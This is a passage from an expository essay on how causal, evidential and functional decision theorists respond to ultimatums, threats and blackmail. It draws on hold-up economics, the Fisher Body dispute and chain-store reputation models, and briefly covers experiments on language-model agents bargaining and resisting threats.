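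A causal responder that values only money has no reason to set a minimum above $1. The proposer doesn't see the minimum before making the offer, so a higher one can't improve the offer and may cause the responder to reject money. A model that sets a $30 minimum must therefore value something besides its own payoff, follow a rule of refusal, or be repeating what people do. A model's offer is harder to interpret than its minimum, because a causal proposer would offer $1 to another causal reasoner but $40 or $50 to someone like Calvillo and Burgeno's students. A generous offer may therefore only reflect a belief about the other player.

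How the question is asked also matters. In the human experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues combined, refusals were about 13 percentage points more common when responders had to name a minimum in advance than when they responded to an actual offer. The 2025 prompt includes an example in which the responder accepts $40, which may bias a model's answer towards that amount.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors (2025)* uses models as both proposer and responder, and asks each responder to reason before it decides. The responder then picks a description of its decision from a list that includes accepting an unfavourable offer and rejecting a fair one. This helps distinguish a model that knowingly takes a bad deal from one that doesn't classify the deal as bad.

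If people let such models bargain for them, a model that turns down low offers could help its owner as Schelling's hired agent did, provided the proposer knows beforehand that it will do so. People don't seem to object to such refusals. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models (2026)* found that people judged a refusal by a language model acting for someone to be no less appropriate than a refusal by a human.

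## When does it pay to threaten a causal reasoner?

The rules of the ultimatum game commit the proposer to his offer, so he gives up nothing to make it binding. A threatener has to arrange its own commitment, and it loses something if the target refuses. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how likely the target is to give in, and a causal reasoner always gives in to a threat it believes.

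### The target's sum and the threatener's

In the first section's example, the threatener demands P = 10, and the damage would cost the target L = 100 and the threatener K = 5.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The target pays | +10 | −10 |
| The target refuses and the threatener does the damage | −5 | −100 |
| The target refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

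These payoffs meet the conditions for extortion in *extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The threatener does best if the target pays, but paying leaves the target worse off than if there had been no threat. If the threatener does the damage, both end up worse off.

Let e be the probability the target assigns to the damage following a refusal. Paying costs the target P = 10, and refusing costs it eL = 100e on average. It should pay if P < eL, which here means e > 0.1.

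Now let y be the chance that the target pays. If the threatener has bound itself to do the damage after a refusal, its average gain is

yP − (1 − y)K = 10y − 5(1 − y)

This is positive if y is greater than K/(P + K), which is 5/15, or one third. The threatener gains 2.5 on average by threatening someone who pays half the time, and loses 1.25 on average by threatening someone who pays a quarter of the time.

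A causal reasoner's y is 0 when e is below 0.1 and 1 when e is above 0.1. A threatener that can convince it that e is above 0.1 collects 10 every time, and could ask for more. A causal reasoner that puts e at 0.5 will pay anything under 50, and one that is certain of the damage will pay 99.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives three conditions under which extortion works well. The threatener must stand to gain much more than it could lose, the target must stand to save much less by refusing than it could lose, and the damage must hurt the target much more than the threatener. In the example, the threatener could gain 10 or lose 5, while the target could save 10 by refusing or lose another 90. If the first two conditions hold strongly enough, the third follows, so it adds little.

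A threat can still be worth making when the damage hurts the threatener more. If K were 200, y would have to be above 200/210, or about 95%. Few threateners could be that sure an ordinary person would give in, but one facing a known causal reasoner might be.

### Why the threatener needs a binding device

The threatener's calculation assumes that it will do the damage. A causal threatener that hasn't bound itself in advance won't, as backward induction showed. The lecture notes *credible commitments* point out that the maker of a threat loses something if the threat fails, whereas the maker of a promise loses something if the promise succeeds. The threatener therefore has to commit in advance to taking that loss.

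Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the target unsure of what would be rational, or appear irrational. The first two suit a causal threatener because either one causes the target to pay. If it costs 2 to build a machine that automatically does the damage if the target refuses, the threatener builds it, collects 10 and keeps 8.

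The machine doesn't have to be certain to work. Suppose it does the damage after only 20% of refusals. The target still pays, because it would lose 20 on average by refusing. The threatener now loses only 1 on average when the target refuses, so the threat is worth making if y is above 1/11, or about 9%, instead of one third.

Anger can commit someone to carrying out a threat, as a machine can. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) tested a model in which anger depends on people's beliefs, so that a message sent beforehand can commit the sender to costly punishment. Their experiment compared people who could send such messages with people who couldn't, and the results supported the model. If revenge were worth 8 to an angry threatener, doing the damage would leave it 3 better off, so it would want to go ahead, and its threat would be what Schelling calls a warning. A causal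 reasoner could do the same if it valued revenge, but not if it cared only about the payoffs in the table.

This is why *Factors of extortion scenarios*, another post on extortion, suggests that targets might ignore threats from pure causal reasoners, although a causal reasoner would give in to a credible enough threat. The advice is safe only if the target knows that the threatener has no device. If one threatener in five has a device and the target can't tell which, e is 0.2. Refusing loses 20 on average, so a causal reasoner pays all five.

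The four without machines risk nothing, since they can drop the threat if the target refuses. If bluffers lose nothing by trying, more of them have a reason to make threats until only about one threat in ten is genuine. If the genuine share fell below that, the causal reasoner would start refusing.

### Mechanical Blackmail

Decision theorists have built cases in which the threatener also predicts the target's response. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a researcher who obtains the source code of an AI system that trades on the stock market. He has a virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million. Once he releases it, only a $100 million payment from the system within a day can stop it. He is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if he is quite sure the system will pay.

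Yudkowsky and Soares call their version Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent and just as much to her. It works as follows:

1. She writes a program that will publish the information 24 hours after it starts. She can't stop it once it is running.
2. She predicts whether the agent would pay $1,000 on receiving a blackmail letter. She predicts perfectly.
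3. If she predicts that it would pay, she runs the program, which sends the letter automatically. Otherwise she does nothing.
4. If the agent sends her the $1,000 in time, the program stops.

Here P is $1,000, and L and K are each $1,000,000. The threat is worth making only if y is above 1,000,000/1,001,000, or about 99.9%. A blackmailer who could only guess would leave the agent alone, so her plan needs the prediction as well as the program.

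Now suppose the letter arrives. A causal reasoner concludes that the program is already running and that nothing it does now can change that. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the reasoner pays.

An evidential reasoner pays too. It has read the letter, so its choice is no evidence about what has already happened, as with the visible million. Refusing would only be evidence that it was about to lose $1,000,000.

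A functional decision theorist refuses to pay because it compares what would follow if its decision procedure gave each answer to a blackmail letter. If the answer is "pay", the blackmailer predicts this and runs the program, and the agent loses $1,000. If the answer is "refuse", she predicts that and never runs the program, so the agent loses nothing. The agent makes the same comparison even after it receives the letter.

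If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent that refuses will never receive a letter. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time. An agent that always pays loses $1,000. An agent that always refuses gets a letter 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, or $900 on average, so the agent should still refuse. Paying and refusing cost the same on average at an error rate of 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which the agent should pay, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They probably mean 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100.

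An agent that follows this rule will occasionally receive a letter that the blackmailer sent by mistake. It will refuse to pay the $1,000 and lose $1,000,000 as a result. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, and a later section discusses their disagreement.

With P = 10 and L = 100, a causal reasoner who has received a threat pays if there is more than a 10% chance that the damage will follow a refusal. A functional decision theorist refuses if an agent known to refuse would receive less than a tenth as many threats as an agent known to pay. If refusing cuts the number of threats from 100 to 5, an agent that refuses loses 500 and one that pays loses 1,000. If refusing cuts the number only to 20, the agent that refuses loses 2,000.

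### Why evidential reasoners pay as well

According to Soares and Fallenstein, both CDT and EDT have agents update on what they have seen and then choose the best available act. Policy-based theories instead have agents choose a policy, a general rule for how to respond. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing a policy can't do worse, because one possible policy is to act on the latest information. An agent that updates first can't follow every policy, since it abandons any plan that looks bad once the letter has arrived.

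In support of this, they note that a variant of CDT that chooses policies refuses to pay for the virus. This variant still counts only causal effects, but it judges them from a point before the researcher makes his prediction, when a policy of refusing would cause him to keep the virus to himself. An ordinary causal reasoner would also choose to refuse if it could commit itself at that point.

Each kind of agent changes its answer at a different point. Suppose the agent in Mechanical Blackmail could permanently fix its response at one of three times.

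| When the agent settles its response | CDT | EDT | Policy-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blackmailer makes her prediction | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| After the prediction, but before checking the post | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| After reading the letter | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

Before the prediction, deciding to refuse causes the blackmailer not to run the program. After the prediction, the program is either running or not, and a causal reasoner would rather plan to pay in case it is running. An evidential reasoner that hasn't checked the post still refuses, because refusing is strong evidence that there is no letter, and it changes its answer only once it reads the letter.

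Evidential reasoners also give in to a threat that has already arrived, but only because they update on the letter. A causal reasoner would pay even if it had never read the letter, as long as the prediction had already been made. For the same reason, it would also pay in Retro Blackmail, where the blackmailer works from an old copy of the reasoner's source code.

Another kind of blackmail works on evidential reasoners but not on causal ones. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an AI system believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the system would pay if it received a letter asking for $100 million. He sends the letter if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and it wouldn't. The letter explains all this.

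An evidential reasoner that receives the message concludes that there is no scandal if it pays and that there is one if it refuses. It would rather lose $100 million than $150 million, so it pays. A causal reasoner refuses because it sees that paying can't make a scandal go away. A functional decision theorist also refuses.

An agent that pays receives the letter in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and loses $100.2 million on average. An agent that refuses loses only $0.6 million on average, all from the scandal itself. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a similar case, called XOR Blackmail, as a decisive objection to EDT. A common defence of EDT in the smoking case is that an agent who notices its own craving already has the evidence that smoking would provide. That defence doesn't help here, because the evidential reasoner pays even if it knows itself perfectly.

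The researcher isn't making a threat in the sense used here, because he wouldn't cause any harm if the system refused. Causal reasoners ignore what their acts indicate about things those acts can't influence. The case shows that this sometimes protects them from exploitation, even though it also makes them give in to real threats.

### What changes the number of threats

One obvious defence is to make a threat more expensive to carry out. In the example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and has a button that would destroy $10,000 of his money at a cost to her of $500. (These are the figures from the table multiplied by 100.) If Bob is certain to respond by pressing a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, pressing hers will cost her $2,500 in total. Her threat is then worthwhile only if the chance that Bob pays is above 71%,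 up from 33%.

That would protect someone who pays half the time, but not a target Alice knows will pay, because she never has to press the button. Bob's counterthreat also has the same weakness as any other threat, because once his money is gone, pressing his button would cost him another $1,000 and gain him nothing. A causal Bob would therefore need a device too.

A cost that the threatener bears even when the target pays is more useful. Suppose that the police catch a fraction c of threateners, whether or not the target pays, and that the penalty is worth 40. The average gain from a threat is then

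10y − 5(1 − y) − 40c

If the target pays half the time, the threat is a losing one when c is above about 6%. If the target is certain to pay, c has to be above 25% for the threat to lose. Driving away trading partners by making threats would have a similar effect, and a target might punish people for threatening it even if they later back down. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the prospect of retaliation, such as prosecution, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare.

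Knowing more about its targets can lead a threatener to make more threats or fewer. Suppose 20% of possible targets pay and the rest always refuse. A threatener that can't tell them apart leaves everyone alone, since 20% is below the one-third threshold. With a test that identifies each type correctly 90% of the time, it will threaten the 26% of targets marked as payers, and about 69% of those will pay.

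But if half of the targets pay, a threatener without a test will threaten everyone. With the test, it will threaten only the half marked as payers, so most of those who refuse won't be threatened. Payers do badly in both cases. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, it is unclear whether agents being able to read each other's source code would help threateners or targets, since either side might commit itself. But transparency helps the threatener if the target is a causal reasoner that hasn't committed itself beforehand.

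*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) argues that blackmailers would probably leave an AI system alone if they believed it would never pay. But it is hard to say what counts as blackmail. An opponent who insists on $80 of a $100 pot seems close to a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 doesn't, and neither does a barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays. A causal reasoner doesn't need to draw this line, because it compares the consequences of agreeing and refusing in each case.

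Paying can be pointless when there are several threateners at once. If eleven of them could each destroy the same asset, worth 100, and each demanded 10, paying them all would cost 110. A causal reasoner would do better to refuse them all, and some of them might then carry out their threats. Threateners that foresee this have less reason to target someone whom many others are already threatening.

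There is a little evidence on how language models respond to threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios, including one in which a fraudulent company will spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models were often as likely to give in to a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend money baking pineapple pizzas, as to a real one.

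A causal reasoner would do neither, since it would pay to avoid a likely loss larger than the demand but would pay nothing to stop someone from baking a pizza. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models had rarely seen pointless threats in their training data, where a person who makes an odd threat usually has some reason to think it will work. They also had to adjust their prompts to get more varied behaviour, and they used models from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

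Their main experiment concerned a defence that makes failed threats less harmful rather than less common. The owner of an AI agent gives it a surrogate goal, such as preventing other people from burning their own money, and makes it care about this as much as about preventing real harm to the owner. Someone who would have threatened to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the owner's business can now threaten to burn $100 instead. Either threat costs the same to carry out and is equally likely to work, but if the agent refuses the second, the owner loses nothing.

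Fine-tuning a model on examples worked about as well as having it translate each surrogate threat into an ordinary one and respond to that. Both worked much better than instructing the model to adopt the surrogate goal. But the benefit depends on the agent sometimes refusing to pay. A causal reasoner always pays when the threat is credible, so the threatener never burns the money and the owner still loses the payment.

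## What does the hold-up problem in economics show?

A causal reasoner's readiness to accept bad terms can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Economists study this as the hold-up problem, in which one party makes an investment that pays off only if a particular partner trades with it, and the partner then demands better terms.

Suppose a supplier can spend 60 on equipment to make parts for one buyer. The parts would be worth 100 to the buyer and nothing to anyone else, so the deal would create a surplus of 40. The two can't settle the price in advance. Once the supplier has spent the money, the buyer makes a single offer, as in the ultimatum game.

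If the buyer offers 1, the supplier ends up with 1 − 60 = −59 by accepting and −60 by refusing. She has spent the 60 either way, so if she reasons causally, she accepts. She can foresee this, so she doesn't buy the equipment. Both sides get nothing instead of sharing a surplus of 40.

A buyer who splits the 100 evenly doesn't solve the problem. The supplier would get 50 after spending 60, so she still wouldn't invest.

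The supplier would invest if the buyer expected her to refuse anything under 80. He would then offer 80 and keep 20, and she would be 20 ahead after paying 60 for the equipment. But the buyer knows that a causal supplier who has already paid for the equipment would rather have 79 than nothing.

The buyer has a similar problem. He would promise to pay 80, since keeping 20 is better than having no deal. But once the supplier has invested, he gets 99 by offering 1 and only 20 by keeping his word, so she has no reason to believe a causal buyer's promise. Either of them could solve this with a binding device, such as a contract under which the supplier pays a friend 100 if she sells the parts for less than 80.

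### Why moving first hurts the supplier

Like Ada in chicken, the supplier does something irreversible before the other side chooses. Ada's move removes her option of giving in, but the supplier's ruins her bargaining position, because she can no longer keep her 60 and walk away and can still give in on the price.

The causal reasoner gives in to hold-up, as she does to blackmail. But a blackmailer profits from targets who give in, whereas the buyer earns nothing from a supplier who expects to give in, because she can decline to invest. He would earn 20 from a supplier who insisted on 80, so he has a reason to help her protect herself, while a blackmailer has no such reason. The economist Oliver Williamson made a similar distinction in a 1983 article (abstract in *credible commitments*). He observed that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly alongside irreversible,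 specialised investments, but that people make commitments to support an exchange and threats to gain an advantage over a rival.

### The theory

*The holdup game* (2020) traces the modern use of the term "hold-up" to the economist Victor Goldberg in 1976. He pointed out that a firm has several possible suppliers before it builds a plant at a particular site, but once the plant is built, its chosen supplier faces less competition and can "hold up" the firm. Williamson (1985) called this change the "fundamental transformation".

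Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, showed how to calculate how much a party stands to lose in a hold-up. In their example, a printer installs a press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 for running it. Another publisher would pay $3,500 for the same service. If the first publisher cuts his payment to slightly more than $3,500, the printer's best option is still to accept, although he loses almost $2,000 a day.

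The printer can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that can't quickly find another press loses a lot if printing stops, so the printer might invent breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers usually own their presses and book publishers usually don't. A book can wait, and a press anywhere in the country can print it.

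Hold-up moves money from one firm to another, and the fear of it also makes firms wasteful. They keep spare facilities and larger stocks than they would otherwise need, and they avoid specialised equipment even when it is more efficient.

Klein and colleagues expected firms to merge when the sums at risk were large. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) objected that this doesn't explain what a merger changes, since a self-interested owner who sells the firm and stays on becomes an equally self-interested employee. They argued that no contract can cover every situation, and that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. For example, if a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run, the owner of the press can refuse. Hart later developed the theory of incomplete contracts with the economist John Moore.

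In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides always reach an efficient deal in the end because they can renegotiate freely once they know what they need. The inefficiency arises earlier, when each side decides how much to invest based on the share of the gains it expects to get, and ownership affects that share.

For example, suppose the supplier's 60 is the cost of her work in setting up a machine, and another customer would pay 40 for the parts. If she owns the machine, she and the buyer together gain 60 when she sells to the buyer instead of the other customer. An even split of that gain gives her 40 + 30 = 70, so the work is worth doing. If the buyer owns the machine, she has nothing to sell elsewhere, so an even split gives her only 50 and she doesn't do the work. Owning the machine wouldn't be enough to make the work worthwhile if the buyer could make one final offer, because a causal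 supplier would accept 41.

### The dispute over Fisher Body

The usual example of hold-up is General Motors' (GM's) purchase of Fisher Body, a maker of car bodies. According to Klein and colleagues, GM agreed in 1919 to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. This protected Fisher, which had to buy machinery that was useful only for GM's cars. To protect GM, the contract set the price at Fisher's costs plus 17.6%, limited it to what other customers paid, and sent disputes to arbitration.

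Demand for closed cars then rose much faster than expected. Klein and colleagues say that GM found the price too high and that Fisher refused to build its plants next to GM's. Klein later added that Fisher used too much labour, since every extra dollar of labour costs earned it another 17.6 cents. On this account, the clause that protected Fisher allowed it to hold up GM, and GM ended the problem by buying Fisher in 1926.

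Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, rejected almost all of this. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and the 1926 purchase covered only the remaining 40%. Fisher's plants weren't far from GM's, and Coase found "no evidence that a holdup occurred". Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, concluded that the relationship before the merger showed "trust rather than opportunism".

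Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, found no documents recording a dispute over Fisher Body's production methods. The claim that there was one rested on testimony that Alfred Sloan, GM's former head, gave about 30 years later. Freeland argues that GM bought the rest of Fisher Body mainly because it feared that the Fisher brothers would leave and because new plants were hard to finance.

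He also argues that the brothers did hold up GM, but only after the merger made them employees. According to *The holdup game*, William du Pont described their threat to leave together as "almost a hold up" in 1934. GM could buy the machines but not the brothers' knowledge.

Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepts that all the plants Fisher built for GM in 1922–24 were next to GM's, but replies that Fisher could have won better terms by threatening not to build there, without ever carrying out the threat. That is possible, but the location of the plants no longer supports the hold-up story, though it was once the main evidence for it. The case is now a weak example of firms merging to escape hold-up, but this doesn't affect the logic of the supplier's problem.

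### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a long contract that fixes the price before the supplier invests. If a court would make the buyer pay 80, the supplier can safely buy the equipment. But courts are slow and contracts leave gaps. Klein and colleagues cite the manufacturer Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the courts hadn't decided the cases, and the customers who had settled had accepted much less than the contracts promised. A printer can also exploit the delay, because illegally removing his press can hurt a newspaper long before a judge orders him to bring it back.

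Coase was nevertheless sceptical that such risks often force firms to merge. When he visited American companies in 1932, businessmen told him that contracts could deal with the risks. A customer might buy the specialised equipment itself and leave it in the supplier's plant. He also found that A. O. Smith, which made car frames with machinery largely specific to GM's cars, had worked harmoniously with GM for decades. Firms like these may also rely on the prospect of future business, which the next section discusses.

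Common ownership removes the dispute over who controls the machines, but it creates other problems. Grossman and Hart point out that a parent company can't bind itself to intervene in its subsidiary only when intervention would help, because nobody can list those occasions in advance. The subsidiary's manager may therefore put in less effort than an independent owner would. The parent company also doesn't own what people know, as GM discovered.

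Another remedy is a hostage, meaning something valuable that one party loses if it breaks the agreement. Suppose the buyer deposits 80 with a third party and forfeits it unless he pays the supplier 80. Offering 1 would leave him with 99 − 80 = 19, while paying 80 leaves him with 20, so he pays. If the deposit went to the supplier, she might falsely accuse him of breaking the agreement. The buyer and supplier can also exchange hostages, so that both lose if the deal collapses.

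Klein and colleagues describe a soft ice cream chain that made its franchisees buy all their equipment except one patented part, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. The equipment was worth much less without that part, so a franchisee who let quality slip and lost the franchise would lose a lot of money. But the arrangement also let the chain hold up its franchisees. The damage that cheating them would do to the value of its brand partly restrained it.

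Economists have also tried to design contracts that still work if the parties can renegotiate them. One is the option contract, which gives one side the right to trade at a fixed price. Suppose a court can't judge the quality of the parts. If the supplier has the right to sell them for 80, she can skip the investment, deliver worthless parts and collect 80. If the buyer has the right to buy them for 80, a causal buyer won't use it, because he can wait until she has invested and then offer 1. Standard theory therefore predicts that such contracts can't help when the supplier's investment directly benefits the buyer.

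Hoppe and Schmitz, in *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, tested this with 490 participants and found that option contracts increased investment significantly compared with no contract. They explain this with Hart and Moore's idea that people treat a contract as a reference point for what they deserve. Someone who gets less may feel cheated and retaliate, which a purely causal and selfish bargainer wouldn't do.

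Secrecy can also help. Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017) cite theoretical work in which people invest more if the other side can't observe the investment. A buyer who doesn't know whether the supplier has already invested has to worry that a very low offer will drive the supplier away.

### What people do in the laboratory

*Promises, Threats and Fairness* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004) tested almost exactly the supplier's problem on students in Stockholm. One player could invest 60 kronor (about $8) to create 100, and the other then proposed a split. The investor could accept it or refuse, in which case neither got any of the 100. Everyone played once, anonymously. In some sessions, one side could send a non-binding written message.

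| | No messages | Supplier could write | Buyer could write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Suppliers who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to those who invested | 48.6 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Their average profit | −12.9 | −6.4 | +8.8 |

If both players were selfish causal reasoners, nobody would invest. Yet a third invested even without messages, and the most common offer was 80, which splits the surplus of 40 evenly. Investing paid off on average only when the buyer could send a message. Investment rose when either player could write, but the rise was statistically significant only when the supplier could.

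Ten buyers whose partners invested had promised them 70 or 80, and all ten kept their promise. Threats were much less reliable. Nine suppliers threatened to refuse any offer below the amount they had asked for. Five of their buyers offered less, and four of those five suppliers accepted, including one who took 30 after saying she would refuse anything under 80.

These are small numbers, but Ellingsen and Johannesson offer a plausible explanation, which combines the dislike of inequality from the ultimatum game with a personal cost of breaking one's word. A supplier who refuses an offer of 50 finishes 60 behind the buyer, with −60 against 0. If she accepts, she also finishes 60 behind, with −10 against 50. Refusing therefore costs her money without making the result any fairer. In the model, the lowest offer she will accept is

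(100α + c) / (1 + 2α)

where α is her dislike of being behind and c is the cost to her of backing down from a threat. With α = 1 and no threat, this is about 33. The experiment suggests that c is about 24, which raises it to about 41. She would need at least 60 to cover her investment.

A buyer who dislikes inequality gets less satisfaction from money he takes unfairly, so his promises are more credible. They can work even if breaking them would bother him only a little.

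The results also depend on how people bargain. In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?* (2004), Ellingsen and Johannesson had both sides claim a share instead of letting the buyer make a final offer. Investment was low without messages, and a message from one side helped them make compatible claims. Ellingsen and Robles show that the theoretical prediction of underinvestment depends on the bargaining rules and on which equilibrium one expects. By contrast, The Economics Network's *The hold-up problem* describes a classroom version in which backward induction predicts behaviour well, unlike in the ultimatum game.

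The result on threats may not apply to blackmail. The suppliers were the weaker side once they had invested, so carrying out a threat hurt them badly, while the buyers could easily afford to keep their promises. Ellingsen and Johannesson suggest testing the opposite case, in which a kidnapper makes the threats and a hostage makes the promises.

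## Can reputation make a causal reasoner resist threats?

The suppliers in the Stockholm experiment met their buyers only once and anonymously, so refusing a bad offer couldn't get them a better one later. But a causal reasoner that expects more threats will refuse if doing so would deter enough rivals to have better effects than giving in.

### One refusal against many payments

Suppose a threatener comes back every round, demands P = 10 and does L = 100 of damage if the target refuses. Let d be the weight the target puts on the next round compared with this one. A d of 0.95 might mean that the target is slightly impatient, or that there is a 5% chance after each round that the two never meet again. Paying every time costs

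P + dP + d²P + … = P/(1 − d)

If one refusal would end the threats for good, refusing costs L once, while paying forever costs P/(1 − d). The causal reasoner therefore refuses if L is the smaller cost. With P = 10 and L = 100, it refuses only if d is above 0.9. Paying forever costs 200 at d = 0.95, so the reasoner refuses, but only 50 at d = 0.8, so it pays.

This assumes that the threatener takes the refusal as a sign that the reasoner will refuse again. A threatener with K = 5 keeps making threats as long as it thinks the chance of payment is above one-third, and it may attribute the refusal to a mistake or a temporary shortage of cash. At d = 0.95, the later payments are worth 190 and refusing costs 90 more than paying now, so refusing is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 47% of the later threats.

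The payoffs alone don't determine how threateners will interpret a refusal. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, studied the same problem in another setting, where a firm faces an endless series of possible competitors. In one equilibrium, the firm would fight any competitor, so none appears. The condition for this, in the terms used here, is L < P/(1 − d). In another, everyone challenges the firm and it always gives way, because fighting would change nobody's expectations. There are uncountably many others, such as one in which the firm gives way to every twentieth competitor and would fight the rest.

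A threatener can also demand less each time. At d = 0.95, a target that could end the threats with one refusal would still pay any demand below 5, because paying 5 every time would be worth 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 in total. Demands just below 5 would therefore extract just under 100, which is also the most that a single threat could extract. So against one persistent threatener that knows d, being able to refuse spreads the loss over time but doesn't reduce it.

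### The chain-store paradox

The calculation changes if everyone knows which round is the last. The economist Reinhard Selten showed this in 1978 with the example of a chain store that has branches in 20 towns. In each town, one potential competitor decides in turn whether to open a shop. If a competitor opens, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. It seems the store should fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

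In the twentieth town, however, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market. The twentieth competitor can work this out and opens, whatever happened in the earlier towns. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody, so the store shares that market as well. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth town and every earlier one. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, all 20 competitors open and the store never fights.

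A causal reasoner that expects exactly 20 threats has the same problem. It pays 10 each time and loses 200, although a single refusal would have cost it 100 if that had ended the threats. Even 19 refusals wouldn't help, because the last threatener would still expect it to pay. Selten accepted the argument as valid, but said that in the store's place he would fight early competitors anyway, and he thought most people would too.

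The argument requires the store's payoffs to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, the first competitor knows that the store would rather share, but the store isn't sure whether the second competitor knows this. Fighting the first competitor would lower the store's payoff by 0.2 but have an even chance of keeping out the second, which is worth 1. The store would therefore fight, and the first competitor foresees this and stays away.

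Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed treating such games as one-person decision problems, in which each player assigns probabilities to later choices and works backwards. This suits a causal reasoner, which needs only beliefs about what its acts will cause. With 20 threats and no discounting, it should refuse the first if it expects refusal to prevent more than 47% of the other 19, the same figure as before.

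The difficulty is justifying those probabilities. If the threateners reason as Selten's competitors do, the right figure is 0%.

### A small chance of stubbornness

Two papers published together in 1982 explained why the figure might be much higher. Kreps and Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, supposed that competitors see a small chance that the store enjoys a price war. Milgrom and Roberts supposed that competitors see a small chance that the store follows a simple rule of always fighting. In both models, a price war makes competitors think the store is more likely to be stubborn, so an ordinary store has a reason to imitate a stubborn one.

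In an example from Kreps and Wilson, a competitor gains 0.5 if the store shares the market and loses 0.5 if the store fights, so the competitor opens only if the chance of a fight is below half. The store loses 1 by fighting and gets nothing by sharing. Suppose the store earns 2 in each town where nobody opens, and the competitors think there is a 10% chance that it is stubborn. The table shows what happens in a town if they still put that chance at 10% when the town's turn comes.

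| Towns left, including this one | Chance that an ordinary store would fight | Overall chance of a fight | Competitor | Chance that the store is stubborn, after a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | Opens | 100% |
| 2 | 11% | 20% | Opens | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 40% | Opens | 25% |
| 4 | 78% | 80% | Stays away | 12.5% |
| 5 or more | 100% | 100% | Stays away | 10% |

The second row shows why the ordinary store randomises. If it always shared with two towns left, a fight would prove that the store was stubborn and scare off the last competitor, so an ordinary store would want to fight. But if it always fought, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would open anyway, so the store would gain nothing by fighting. The store therefore fights just often enough that a fight raises the chance that it is stubborn to 50%. The last competitor is then indifferent between opening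 and staying away, and stays away half the time, which makes the store indifferent between fighting and sharing.

Competitors therefore open in at most the last three towns, however many there are. If they put the chance of stubbornness at only one in a thousand, they still stay away while more than ten towns remain. Over a long enough series of towns, the ordinary store earns nearly 2 per town for any chance above zero, and nothing if the chance is exactly zero.

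A target of threats needs a longer series, because refusing costs it 90 more than paying and each threat it prevents saves only 10. If fewer than nine rounds are still to come, an ordinary causal reasoner can't recover that cost, so it pays. Kreps and Wilson find that the basic pattern survives in such cases if the series is long enough, but that a player who cares too little about the future gives way at the first challenge. With the figures used here, their threshold is d = 0.9, the same as in the simple calculation.

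Evidence from real markets that a reputation for fighting deters rivals is at most suggestive. Milgrom and Roberts cite government studies from the early twentieth century that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals, but concede that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter later ones. They also suggest that price wars with the coffee brand Maxwell House may have discouraged Procter & Gamble from bringing its Folger's brand to New York City.

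### How much a patient target can secure

In 1989, Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result. They considered a long-lived player that meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. If the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the player always takes a certain action, a patient enough player can secure nearly what it would get by publicly committing to that action. This holds in every equilibrium, whatever other types the opponents think possible.

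A threatener that plays once makes a threat only if it puts the chance of refusal below two-thirds. Since a stubborn target always refuses, each refused threat raises the estimated chance that the target is stubborn by a factor of more than 1.5. If this chance starts at one in a thousand, it can rise this way at most 17 times, because an eighteenth rise would take it above 100%. Threateners therefore stop making threats after at most 17 refusals.

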